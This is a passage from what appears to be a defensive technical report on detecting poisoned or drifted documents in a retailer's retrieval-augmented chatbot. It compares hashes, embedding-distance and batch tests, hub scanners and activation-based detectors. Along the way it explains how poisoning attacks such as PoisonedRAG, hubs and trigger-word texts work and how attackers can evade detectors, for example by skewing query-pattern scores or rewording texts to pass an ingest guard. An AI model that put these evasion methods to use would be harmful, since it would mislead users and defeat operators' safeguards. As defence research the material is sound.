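| New chunk size | Stay the same | Nearly all change | Most new chunks have no old version to compare with |

A corpus can change a lot without making answers worse. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tested this with 203 questions on technical documentation for LangChain. In a copy of the corpus from October 2025, 202 still had documents that supported the answer. Functions had often moved to competing toolkits, such as LlamaIndex, whose files were also in the corpus. The retrieval systems tested also ranked much the same on the old and new copies. A distance monitor could have raised many alarms over these changes even though nearly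 all the questions could still be answered. However, the result depends on having several related code collections in one corpus, and the paper notes that on Wikipedia the answer to a question may itself change.

Some drift happens outside the corpus, so checking hashes or stored vectors can't detect it. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) separates changes in what words mean from changes in the facts. If the retailer publishes a new refund policy as a separate file and forgets to delete the old one, the old file keeps its approved hash and its vector. *Poisoned at the Source*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, points out that an outdated policy lies in the same region of the embedding space as its replacement, so a question about refunds can retrieve both. The post recommends giving every chunk a time limit, for example 90 days for product documentation and 7 for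 news, after which somebody has to confirm that it is still current.

### Hash and distance together

If a document has an approved version, the operator can compare the hash of its extracted text with the approved hash, and its stored vectors with the approved vectors.

| Hash | Distance | Harmless causes | Hostile causes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Small | Nothing has changed | None since approval, but the approved text may itself be false | Keep using it until its expiry date |
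| Same | Large | New embedding model, changed settings, database fault | Someone altered the stored vector | Embed the approved text again and compare |
| Changed | Small | Corrected typo, new date, updated figure | A changed number, name or negation | Keep the approved copy in use, check the signature, show a reviewer the exact differences |
| Changed | Large | Rewrite, new sections, a page moved to another address | Someone replaced the document | Keep the approved copy in use, check the signature, review the whole text |

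A document with a changed hash still needs review when its embedding has moved only a small distance, because Frias found that harmful edits often move the embedding less than legitimate rewrites do. These changes are the easiest to approve without checking, especially if reviewers see dozens of corrected typos a week. A program that marks the changed words would show "30" and "90" side by side, and the reviewer could check them in seconds. For figures that normally change once a year, Patil's tracker also flags a change at the wrong time.

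If the signature is valid and the legal team confirms the new return period, the operator stores the new hash and vectors as the approved version.

### When the hash matches but the vector has moved

An unchanged text should get practically the same vector each time the same model embeds it with the same settings. If its stored vector has changed, the cause is in the model, the ingestion pipeline or the database.

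The number of vectors that have moved helps identify the cause. If all of them moved on the same day, somebody probably changed the model or a setting, such as an instruction that the pipeline adds before each text. If only one moved, such as the refund policy's, the cause is more likely to be in the database. A half-finished upgrade moves thousands of vectors and leaves thousands unchanged.

The operator can then embed the approved text again, using the model and settings recorded at approval. If this reproduces the approved vector, the stored one was altered or damaged after approval, and the operator should restore the approved vector and check who had write access. If it reproduces the stored vector instead, the service behind the recorded model name has probably changed. VectorPin's signed records make the comparison easier because they tie each vector to a text and a model.

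The comparison needs some tolerance because results differ slightly between computers. A post on tianpan.co suggests that the same document should differ by less than 0.005 in cosine distance between model versions, and that a difference above 0.05 calls for re-indexing. The post gives no source for either number. The 0.005 threshold would also be a poor test for changed text, because Patil's altered figures moved the embedding by only about 0.001 on average.

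### Comparing a whole batch with the baseline

New subjects usually arrive in many documents at once, so a test on a whole batch can detect a shift that is hard to see in any one document. The simplest such test measures how far the batch's centroid lies from the baseline's:

shift = ‖c_new − c_base‖

Even a batch with exactly the same mix of subjects will show some shift by chance. If a typical document lies at a distance s from the baseline's centroid, the chance shift is about:

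s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here n is the number of baseline documents and m the number of new ones. With s = 0.8, n = 10,000 and m = 500, it is about 0.04. A shift of 0.30 would therefore be clear evidence that the mix of subjects had changed.

However, comparing centroids can miss a change. In the earlier two-topic corpus, half the documents lay at 0 degrees and half at 90. A batch of stray documents at 45 degrees has a centroid in the same direction as the baseline's, so the cosine distance between the two centroids is 0.

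The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole spread of the two sets. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest gap that any function from a certain family, limited in size, can have between its average over one set and its average over the other. In practice, a program calculates it from the similarities of pairs:

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y)

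x and x′ are two different baseline documents, and y and y′ are two different new ones. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the same formula, it adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. A common choice for the similarity κ is:

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. σ controls how quickly it falls and is commonly set to the median distance between documents. In the two-topic example, with σ = 1 for simplicity, the average similarity is 0.57 within the baseline, 1 within the stray batch and 0.56 between them. MMD² is then about 0.45, whereas it would be about 0 for a batch with the same mix as the baseline.

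To find out whether a value could be due to chance, the program repeatedly pools the two sets, shuffles them, splits them again and recalculates MMD². The shift is usually called significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as the original. The program should shuffle whole documents rather than chunks, because chunks from the same document resemble each other and shuffling them separately would make chance shifts look significant.

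Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested such methods on simulated changes to image datasets. These are the shares of changes that the best version of the MMD test detected:

| Share of the batch that had changed | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 44% |
| 50% | 41% | 60% |
| 100% | 53% | 78% |

Testing each dimension separately, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests, worked about as well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may be better suited to batches where only a tenth of the items are unusual. They do not offer their tests as a defence against attackers. The rates for text embeddings could be quite different.

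The mathematics explains why small shares are so hard to detect. If a share ε of the batch comes from a new source and the rest resembles the baseline, then:

MMD²(mixed batch) = ε² × MMD²(batch from the new source alone)

Suppose a batch containing only garden furniture documents has an MMD² of 0.40. If those documents make up half the batch, the value falls to 0.10, which is still easy to detect in a few hundred documents. If there are five poisoned texts among a million new documents, and they are just as unusual, the value is 0.00000000001. The estimate's random error is roughly one divided by the number of documents, or about 0.000001, which is about 100,000 times larger than the signal. Comparing a million new documents with an equally large baseline also involves about a trillion pairs. Rabanser and colleagues ran the MMD test on no more than 1,000 new images at a time because the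 amount of computation grows so quickly.

A significant shift is also not necessarily harmful. When Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found a significant difference between the training and test images, partly because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. Their method for judging harm classified the difference as harmless. A month of new documents at the retailer will rarely be a random sample of the old ones, so with enough documents the test will nearly always find a significant difference.

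### Five hundred product sheets and one notice

Suppose the retailer's monitor has a threshold of 0.35. In one week, a furniture supplier delivers 500 product sheets through its usual signed feed, and a notice about furniture refunds arrives from an unknown website.

| | 500 product sheets | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the baseline's centroid | 0.42 on average | 0.38 |
| Above the threshold of 0.35 | 480 of 500 | Yes |
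| Distance from the sheets' own centroid | 0.10 on average | 0.50 |
| Source | Known supplier, valid signatures | No provenance record |

A monitor that scores each document separately raises 481 alarms and ranks the notice as less unusual than the average product sheet. A batch test helps explain the 480 alarms for the sheets. If the average similarity is 0.50 within the baseline, 0.70 within the sheets and 0.40 between them, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.70 − 0.80 = 0.40. If none of 999 shuffles produces a value close to 0.40, the retailer can conclude that a group of documents on a new subject has arrived, which is consistent with its contract with the supplier. Adding the notice to the batch changes MMD² by less than 0.01, so the batch test can't detect it.

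The retailer should hold the notice until somebody has read it. The notice may be legitimate, since any new source is unknown at first. For the sheets, a person can read a sample and then build a separate furniture baseline. The program scores the remaining sheets against that baseline. Reading the sample gives little protection by itself, because if one of the 500 sheets is poisoned, a sample of 25 has a 95% chance of missing it.

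Documents that move together can still be poisoned. An attacker who takes over the supplier's account can send 500 false sheets with valid signatures, and the texts that CleanBase is designed to detect are also similar to one another. The retailer should raise its threshold only for this supplier's documents. If it raised the threshold for all documents during the launch, an attacker could wait until then to insert false ones from another source.

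### Updating the baseline without handing it over

A baseline has to take in new subjects eventually. Capping the attacker's share of the new baseline documents limits how far a patient attacker can move it. For a baseline of fixed size that replaces old points with new ones, Kloft and Laskov show that the expected movement of the centroid, measured in multiples of the distance limit, stays below:

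ν / (1 − ν)

Here ν is the share of new points that the attacker supplies. However long the attack lasts, the centroid moves on average by at most 0.11 times the distance limit when ν is 10%, 1 times the limit at 50%, and 3 times at 75%. If the attacker supplies every new point, the movement has no such bound.

The formula assumes that harmless documents keep coming from the same distribution, centred on the original centroid, but ordinary drift would violate this assumption. The formula covers only a single centroid, not a nearest-neighbour score. The cap has to apply to all unverified sources together, because one attacker can open many accounts.

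Changing which old point the program discards doesn't help. Kloft and Laskov tried removing the point closest to each new one, which might be expected to keep the baseline varied. The attack still progressed steadily, and with high-dimensional data it went faster than against a simpler replacement rule. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so this result is discouraging for RAG operators. Stopping updates when false alarms rise is a more useful safeguard in their analysis, because a centroid that an attacker has dragged away starts to reject ordinary documents.

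It is safer to decide separately whether a document enters the corpus and whether it enters the baseline. The chatbot can use a customer's forum post that passes the checks, but the post should enter the baseline only after a person has read and approved it. The operator can also keep the original reference set frozen and measure how far the current baseline has moved from it. If the centroid moves by 0.01 a month and the monthly limit is 0.05, no update raises an alarm, but the total could reach 0.24 after two years. A second limit of 0.15 on the distance from the frozen set would trigger a review after about 15 months.

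That review may well find that the retailer has simply started selling furniture. In that case, a person approves a new reference set and keeps the old one, along with its document hashes, embedding model, chunk size, thresholds and approver's name. If someone later finds a poisoned document in the new set, the operator can go back to the old one.

### After a change of embedding model

Models of embedding drift often treat an embedding-model upgrade as a rotation of the whole space. *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026), a pilot study on artificial data, simulates a model change as a random rotation plus a little noise, and gradual topic changes as a separate series of much smaller rotations. A rotation preserves the angles between documents, so it does no harm if the operator converts the whole corpus, but converting only part of it is dangerous.

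In the earlier two-number example, the question about sending something back was at (1, 0), the refund policy at (4, 3) and the delivery page at (5, 12). Suppose a new model rotates every point by 90 degrees, which moves the question to (0, 1).

| Chunk | Similarity if re-embedded | Similarity if still on the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Delivery page | 0.38 | 0.92 |

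If the operator has re-embedded both chunks, the refund policy still ranks first. If the operator has re-embedded neither, or only the refund policy, the delivery page ranks first. All the hashes match in each case because no document has changed.

Vejendla measured the effect by searching old vectors with queries from a new model. Without translation, the searches found 59–72% of the text documents that a full re-embedding would have found, and a simple rotation raised this to 95–97%. The untranslated figures are surprisingly high. The two models, MiniLM and MPNet, produce vectors of 384 and 768 numbers, which can't be compared directly, and Vejendla describes a conversion only for a different, older model. There is also no reason for separately trained models to share the same axes, so one would expect such a search to find almost nothing. A mixed database may therefore work less well than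 it did in this test.

Translating queries is harder during re-embedding. In Vejendla's simulation, 5% of a million items received new vectors every hour. A translation layer trained once at the start fell to about 83% of full retrieval quality against the new vectors, while one retrained every hour stayed above 95% for a day.

The case for such a stopgap depends on how long re-embedding takes, and Vejendla's estimates conflict. In one comparison, re-embedding a million items and rebuilding the index takes about 100 hours on a graphics processor. In another, re-embedding the same number takes between half an hour and an hour. If the lower figure is closer, the retailer has little reason to delay re-embedding. It can build the new index alongside the old one and switch when the new one is ready, which avoids most of the downtime.

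When the embedding model changes, the baseline has to change at the same time. The operator embeds the approved reference documents with the new model and recalculates the centroids, covariances and thresholds. Until the operator finishes, it can also keep scoring new documents with the old model.

Before re-embedding, the program should check every stored text against its approved hash. Suppose an attacker changed "30 days" to "90 days" in the stored text but left the old vector in place. Embedding the altered text with the new model would give it a matching vector and remove the mismatch that might have exposed the edit.

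## What does watching a document's behaviour add, and why is it weaker than a hash?

Behavioural detection can expose a planted document that has an ordinary embedding and no approved version to compare it with. It checks what happens when the system uses the document: which questions retrieve it, whether the answers to known questions change, and how the text affects the model's internal activations. When an approved version exists, a hash is stronger because it detects a change before anyone asks a question and gives a definite result.

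### Which questions retrieve a document

Thornton, who tested distance to the centroid on Wikipedia articles and security posts, also measured how often each document came up for two kinds of question. Sensitive questions are the ones an attacker is likely to target, such as how to get past a company's login, and benign questions are ordinary ones. The query-pattern score compares the two:

score(d) = f_sensitive(d) / (f_sensitive(d) + f_benign(d))

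Here f is how often the system retrieves document d for that kind of question. Thornton treats a score near 1 as the signature of a targeted attack, because the system then retrieves the document almost only for sensitive questions.

Suppose the retailer counts questions about refunds as sensitive. If the planted forum post comes up for 40% of them and for 2% of other questions, its score is 40/42, or 0.95. But the genuine refund policy might come up for 60% and 1%, which gives a higher score of 0.98. A high score means that a document is about a sensitive subject, and a person still has to work out which of these documents are false.

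These are the best F1 values for the query-pattern score and two others:

| Score | Wikipedia articles | Security posts |
|---|---|---|
| Query pattern | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Distance to the centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that come up together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

The query-pattern score clearly beat distance on both corpora, but another behavioural method, looking for documents that are retrieved together, did no better than distance. Thornton writes in an online summary of the work that the query-pattern results assume "optimistic thresholding", which presumably means choosing the threshold with knowledge of which documents were poisoned.

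At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the query-pattern score found 66.7% of the poisoned documents on Wikipedia and 16.7% on the security posts. Like Thornton's other detection results, these may rest on as few as six poisoned documents in each corpus, in which case the score found four on Wikipedia and one on the security posts. If there were two documents for each of the nine attacks, or 18 in each corpus, it found 12 and three. With only six, the true recall could be from 22% to 96% on Wikipedia and up to 64% on the security posts, so recall might not differ between the two. The F1 values don't show which count is right, because they fit 18 documents but not six on Wikipedia, and six but not 18 on the security posts.

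The Wikipedia result is also odd. Harmless questions retrieved the planted documents 50–70% of the time, so their scores would be only about 0.6 to 0.7 even if the target question always retrieved them. The planted documents may have stood out because hardly any genuine Wikipedia articles come up for a question about hacking, whereas many genuine posts on a security site do.

Thornton converts the 0.01% into about ten alerts a day on Wikipedia and seven on the security posts. These numbers are 0.01% of each corpus, so they are daily counts only if the monitor rescores every document each day. A harmless document with a high score would probably keep it, so after the first day the reviewer would mostly see repeat alerts.

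Thornton also describes watching for a sudden rise in retrievals of a long-dormant document, but did not test this because it requires months of real use. The retailer's page on Christmas delivery dates would show the same rise every December, even if nobody had tampered with it.

### Documents that come up for everything

A hub is a document that is retrieved for many unrelated questions. Some hubs arise naturally, because a few points in a space with hundreds of dimensions tend to be close neighbours of many others. An attacker can also create one.

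Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe a free tool from Cisco that searches a vector database for hubs. It runs 10,000 sample queries, half of them random items from the corpus and half the centres of clusters, and records the top 20 results for each. An item gets more credit for a high rank or a close match, and its total credit gives its hub rate h. The tool then measures how unusual the rate is:

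z(d) = (h(d) − median of all h) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median gap between the hub rates and their median. Many versions multiply it by a constant. Suppose five documents have hub rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 40%. The median is 3% and the MAD is 1%, so the last document scores 37. With the mean and standard deviation, it would score only about 2, because the hub inflates both.

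The tool combines this with other signals. It scores how evenly a document's retrievals are spread over topics, from 0 to 1. Habler and colleagues measured 0.92 for hubs aimed at all questions and 0.06 for hubs aimed at one topic. The tool also checks whether a document keeps coming up after it adds a little noise to the queries.

They planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. Reviewing the ten highest-scoring items would have found nine of the hubs, and reviewing the top twenty would have found all ten. In a collection of about 5,000 financial texts, all five planted hubs ranked in the top five. But the program that made these hubs optimised a vector directly, without writing a matching text. An attacker with write access to the database could plant such a vector, but a customer on the forum would have to write a post whose embedding acted as a hub.

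Habler and colleagues also scanned a million web passages with no attack. The 1,000 highest-scoring passages (0.1%) all had combined scores below 10, compared with 13 to 17 for the planted hubs. But the planted hubs were in much smaller collections, so the comparison may not hold for hubs among a million passages. If the scan used the same 10,000 queries, they produced at most 200,000 results, so at least 800,000 passages never came up. The median and the MAD of the hub rates would then both be zero, and the tool would need some substitute for the MAD to avoid dividing by zero.

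Hubs aimed at a single topic are harder to find. One test included ten of them and 15 harmless hubs that came up for questions on every topic. The AUROC was 0.995, yet the ten highest-scoring items were all harmless, so a reviewer who checked only those would have found none of the planted hubs. When the tool used only questions on the targeted topic, it found all ten. An operator who doesn't know the topic has to scan each topic separately, which multiplies the number of alerts.

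Texts like those of PoisonedRAG, written for one question each, are not hubs at all, because other questions hardly ever retrieve them.

### Where the 84% comes from

Chang, Habler and Narajala write in a blog post introducing the tool that a single hub could rank first for over 84% of test queries. The figure comes from a study of image search by Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They added faint noise to one image, tuned on 100 random captions, and put it in a gallery of 5,000 images. The altered image ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions (84.5%), compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

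Searching for images with text is unusually easy to attack. Captions and images lie in different parts of the embedding space, and a caption's similarity to its own image averaged only 0.31, while the hub's similarity to all the captions averaged 0.39. When Zhang and colleagues searched for images with other images, the hub came first for only 4–20% of queries, depending on the model, although it reached the top ten for 67–91% in a small gallery of 200. A RAG system that compares text with text is more like image-to-image search, so the 84% is a poor guide to its vulnerability.

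Chang and colleagues also mention two demonstrations against real products. In one, a shared document with hidden instructions made Google's Gemini leak private emails, and in the other, a single document misled Microsoft's Copilot. By their description, neither attack required a document that was retrieved for unrelated questions, so these cases are not evidence that anyone has used a hub outside the laboratory.

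### Test questions with known answers

The retailer can also ask its own chatbot a fixed list of, say, 200 questions every night and compare the replies with approved answers. If the chatbot says "90 days" where the approved answer is "30 days", a person checks the passages it retrieved. A program should also compare the passages retrieved for every question with the previous night's, because a planted post can reach the top five before it changes any answers.

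Unlike an embedding distance, this check can respond strongly to one changed digit. It also catches innocent errors, such as an outdated policy that somebody forgot to delete. If the legal team has really extended the return period, the retailer can treat the alarm as a reminder to update the approved answer.

The main weakness is that the list may miss the question the attacker chose. An attack like PoisonedRAG leaves the answers to other questions unchanged, so the list has to include that question, though not necessarily in the same words. If customers ask 5,000 distinct questions and an attacker targets ten at random, a random list of 200 has a 34% chance of including at least one. The chance is higher for an important subject like refunds, which the attacker and the defender are both likely to think of, and lower for a question about one obscure product.

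The closest experimental evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on image search. They tested a defence that runs a bank of typical queries, notes which images keep coming up, and lowers those images' scores. It cut the share of queries for which a general hub came first from 85% to zero. But a hub aimed at a narrow cluster of related queries still came first for 95% of those queries, down from 100%, because the bank contained too few like them. They also point out that if the bank is run only periodically, new items go unchecked until the next run. A post planted just after the retailer's nightly test could mislead customers for almost a day.

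The number of false alarms depends on how consistently the chatbot words its answers. If the program marks 1% of answers as wrong only because their wording changed, 200 questions a night produce two false alarms. Asking the chatbot the question again before alerting anyone would remove most of these.

### What happens inside the model

Several detectors look at the numbers a model computes while it reads the retrieved passages. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, use the activations, the intermediate values in each layer, at the last word of the prompt. They ran attacks on their own RAG systems to collect examples and trained a small neural network on the activations. The network learns to place examples of the same kind close together, using a penalty on three examples at a time:

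penalty = max(distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + margin, 0)

Here a and p are either both correct or both poisoned, and n is of the other kind. The penalty is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin. To judge a new answer, the program finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

RevPRAG caught 96–99.9% of poisoned answers across five open models. Tan and colleagues summarise the false positive rate as close to 1%, but it reached 7.5% in some set-ups. The tests were also simpler than real use, because they included only poisoned examples in which the model gave the attacker's answer and clean examples in which it answered correctly from accurate passages. A real chatbot also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with poisoning, and these tests don't show whether RevPRAG would flag them as poisoned.

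*When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) retested RevPRAG on three sets of questions that require combining several passages, and its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. One plausible reason for the drop is that Ren and colleagues included attacks that failed to change the answer. They were also comparing RevPRAG with their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning it. Two of the five passages were poisoned, but that can't explain the drop, because RevPRAG had done well with two planted texts in the original tests.

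Their method, D-SCAN, measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it writes the next one. For each retrieved document, the program adds up the attention its words receive and divides by the document's length. It converts the results into shares w₁ to w₅ and calculates their entropy:

H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + … + w₅ ln w₅)

If all five documents get an equal share, the entropy H is 1.61. If one gets 80% and the others 5% each, H falls to 0.78. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy under attack, because the model concentrated on the poisoned documents. They trained a simple classifier on entropy and related measures. It reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.93 with ten sampled answers per question and 0.80 to 0.88 with one, and it worked even when the attack failed to change the answer.

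Ren and colleagues' choice of questions may have helped, because an answer that combines several genuine passages spreads attention across them. The retailer's refund question needs only one passage, so attention might concentrate on the genuine policy just as it would on a poisoned one. Ren and colleagues also asked ordinary language models whether the passages were poisoned. Most did little better than guessing, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had higher F1 values than D-SCAN with one answer on all three question sets, and it needs no access to the answering model's internals.

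CEG-RAG, described in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026), also detects poison without using the answering model. Many RAG systems have a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each passage and sorts the passages by relevance. CEG-RAG feeds the reranker's final-layer values to a detector. The detector's training labels show only whether a set of passages contains poison, but it learns to identify which passages are responsible. CEG-RAG then removes those passages and replaces them with lower-ranked ones.

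According to CyberScienceLab's *CEG-RAG* project page, the detector recognised 98% of poisoned sets on MS MARCO, 95% on Natural Questions and 85% on HotpotQA. It was trained and tested only on PoisonedRAG texts. The attack success rate fell to between 6% and 16%, apparently from 100%, which suggests the test included only attacks that had already worked. Removing the attacker's answer often failed to restore the right one, and on HotpotQA only 14% of answers were correct after the repair. The unrounded HotpotQA figures, 16.28% for attack success and 13.95% for correct answers, match 7 and 6 out of 43, so that test may have been very small.

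All three detectors need examples of known attacks for training. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tried to detect attacks without such examples. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, Levi had Llama-3.1-8B summarise up to ten sets of five genuine passages, then replaced one to three passages with PoisonedRAG texts and had the model summarise again. Levi recorded the model's uncertainty about its words, the embedding of the summary, and the model's last-layer activations. For the embeddings and activations, Levi measured the distance from the centre of the genuine examples.

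Grubbs' test, a standard check for a single outlier, then flags a value q if:

|q − m| > G × s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the genuine values. With ten of them and Levi's significance level of 10%, G is about 2.18. The test found 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned cases and missed the other 19.5%. The uncertainty measure found all 2,010 by itself, so the other two measures detected no additional cases. The embeddings alone found 79%, which is useful for an operator who uses a commercial model and sees only its text output.

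Levi did not measure false positives. If the values were normally distributed, a new harmless value would fall outside the limits about 7% of the time for each measure. The rate is probably higher for the two distances, because new summaries lie on average about 11% farther from the centre than the summaries used to calculate it. Levi also ran the test with the targeted question instead of the request for a summary, and again it missed exactly 486 cases. Levi concludes that the operator doesn't need to know the question, but an exact match between two different prompts is surprising and worth checking. The operator still needs trusted passages on the same subject.

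| Detector | Access it needs | Poisoned cases it caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | Activations of the answering model | 96–99.9%; AUROC 0.71–0.75 when retested | 0.1–7.5% |
| D-SCAN | Attention of the answering model | AUROC 0.83–0.93 | All rates combined |
| CEG-RAG | Final layer of the reranker | 85–98% | "Very low" |
| Grubbs' test | Text, word probabilities or activations | 80.5% | Not measured |

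### Why a hash is stronger

A hash comparison can reject an altered refund policy as soon as it arrives, but detectors such as RevPRAG can't check a document until a question retrieves it. If the retailer's chatbot gets 1,000 questions a day and only one in 100,000 concerns the subject of a planted text, the first chance to detect that text comes after about 100 days on average. The query-pattern score for a document that has never been retrieved is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Attacks like Phantom, which are activated by a trigger word in a question, exploit this delay, and their documents remain dangerous throughout it.

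A behavioural score is also only a probability. If RevPRAG caught 98% of poisoned answers with a false positive rate of 1%, and one answer in 10,000 were poisoned, the retailer would get about 100 false alarms for each poisoned answer it caught. A changed hash shows that the file has changed, though the change may be legitimate.

An attacker can also adapt to a behavioural check. A hub aimed at one topic gets past a scan designed for general hubs, and Habler and colleagues leave attackers who know how their detector works to future research. If the retailer calculates query-pattern scores from real customers' questions, the attacker can change the scores by asking questions too. A planted post with 40 retrievals on sensitive questions and 2 on benign ones scores 0.95. If the attacker asks 100 benign questions that retrieve it, its score falls to 0.28. The attacker could also make the genuine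 policy look suspicious by asking sensitive questions that retrieve it. Using a fixed, secret list of questions prevents this manipulation. To get past a hash check, the attacker would have to find a different file with the same SHA-256 value or get the false version approved.

The difference is largest when a document is edited in place. Changing "30 days" to "90 days" in the stored policy barely changes its embedding, even if the system recomputes it, so the same questions still retrieve the policy and its query-pattern and hub scores stay the same. The model may also process the altered policy in much the same way as the original, since the rest of the corpus may not contradict it. The experiments with RevPRAG, D-SCAN, CEG-RAG and Grubbs' test all used added texts, so they provide no evidence about in-place edits. A scheduled question about the return period would catch this edit, but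 a hash catches every edit without anyone having to guess which sentence to ask about.

### Documents that nobody has approved

Watching behaviour is more useful than a hash for the customer's forum post, which has no approved hash to compare against. If the post reads like others about refunds, its distance from the baseline is also small. The questions that retrieve it and what the chatbot says afterwards may be the only signs of trouble. Thornton's results support using these signs. The query-pattern score had 3.5 times the F1 of centroid distance on Wikipedia and 12 times on the security posts, although both ratios are uncertain because there were few attacks.

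The operator can also trigger the behaviour before customers do. The retailer could add each day's new posts to a private copy of the corpus, run its test questions there, and hold back any post that enters the top results for a sensitive question or changes an answer. This removes much of the delay, but a post aimed at a question the retailer hadn't tested would still get through.

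## Do layered checks do better than a single one?

They do if they miss different documents. Suppose two checks each miss 20 of 100 poisoned documents. If their errors are unrelated, the second check misses a fifth of the 20 that got past the first, so only 4 get through. If both checks have the same blind spot, all 20 can get through. For miss rates m₁ and m₂:

share missed by both = m₁ m₂ + r √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

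Here r is the correlation between the errors. With both miss rates at 20%, the combined miss rate is 4% + 16% × r, so a correlation of 0.5 triples it from 4% to 12%.

A second check also adds false alarms. Two unrelated checks that each flag 5% of harmless documents together flag 9.75%. Holding back only the documents that both checks flag would cut the false positive rate to 0.25%, but it would also reduce recall from 80% to 64%.

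### Three layers and one formatting change

*TriShieldRAG* describes three layers, which its tests applied to PoisonedRAG's texts:

| Layer | When it runs | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest guard | Before storage | Repetitive wording, stock phrases, a copy of the question, distance from the corpus centroid |
| Retrieval scorer | After retrieval | Source, words in common with the other retrieved passages, relevance |
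| Model panel | While answering | Whether at least two of three language models agree |

The tests used the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA corpora, with 100 questions for each and five planted texts per question. In the adapted attack, the attacker left the target question out of each text and gave the text an ordinary title.

| Corpus | Attack | No defence | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
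| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The ingest guard accounts for nearly all of the fall from 79% to 1%. It gives 0.5 points to a document that contains the target question word for word, and it blocks any document that scores at least 0.5. Each of the original texts scored 0.5. The adapted texts scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and all 500 got past the guard. Adapting the texts lowered the attack's undefended success rate from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, but lowered it very little on HotpotQA.

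The guard's embedding check never ran because the program didn't calculate the corpus centroid, so every document got an outlier score of zero. These results therefore don't show whether embedding distance would have caught the adapted texts.

The blind spot in the paper's title lies in the other two layers, which both rely on the same retrieved passages. The retrieval scorer calculates:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

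A passage's consistency is high when it shares many words with the others. Planted texts repeat one claim, so they raise each other's consistency. Their consistency overtook that of the genuine passages once they made up 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. With five retrieved passages, two planted ones are enough on the first two corpora. The scorer failed even though the planted documents carried a "poisoned" label in the test, which gave them the lowest source score. A real operator who could apply that label would not need the other layers.

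The panel consisted of Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, from three different companies, but all three read the same passages. A further test on Natural Questions fixed the number of planted texts among the five:

| Planted texts | Attack success rate | Average agreement in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

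*TriShieldRAG* calls agreement "anti-correlated" with correctness, but across these six rows the correlation is weak and positive. Agreement is uninformative here because the models agree about equally often when every passage is genuine and when every passage is false.

The reason the layers did worse than no defence on Natural Questions is also unclear. When the models disagree, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages and queries the models again. The paper attributes the worse result to this step discarding genuine evidence. But in the test with fixed numbers of poisoned texts, the step discarded a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions when nothing was poisoned and on none when three or more texts were poisoned. The two smaller models also outvoted Claude on several questions, which is another possible cause.

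*TriShieldRAG* describes RobustRAG, an earlier method, as better founded. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. This makes the answers independent in a way that they are not when three models read the same set of passages, though it would not help if most of the passages were planted.

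The adapted attack was mild, since it reused the original false passages and involved no optimisation. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection, also reports that defences that look successful against fixed attacks routinely fail when attackers adapt.

### Layers that do the same job

Two effective layers may provide less benefit together than the sum of their separate benefits. A study by He, whose provenance filter for building regulations appeared earlier, tested three layers in every combination. The retrieval layer improved the result by 0.435 without the generation layer but by only 0.148 with it. Both layers dealt with the same poisoned passages, and the generation layer also withheld some answers that would have been correct.

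*RAGuard* (2026) describes a simpler, two-layer defense. One layer trains the retriever to resist poisoned texts, and the other filters documents by checking how the answer changes when each is removed. The filter alone cut the attack success rate to zero, the trained retriever alone left it at 7.2%, and the two together also gave zero. Adding the trained retriever to the filter therefore gave no measurable extra protection on this test, but it did improve the ranking of useful documents.

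### An average can hide an alarm

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, describe an evaluation agent, a program that examines the retrieved passages and the answer. Its poison detector combines five signals: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and distance from the centroid of the retrieved passages. The agent then averages the detector's poison score P with F, the support the passages give the answer, and C, the consistency between passages:

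T = 0.40 F + 0.35 C + 0.25 (1 − P)

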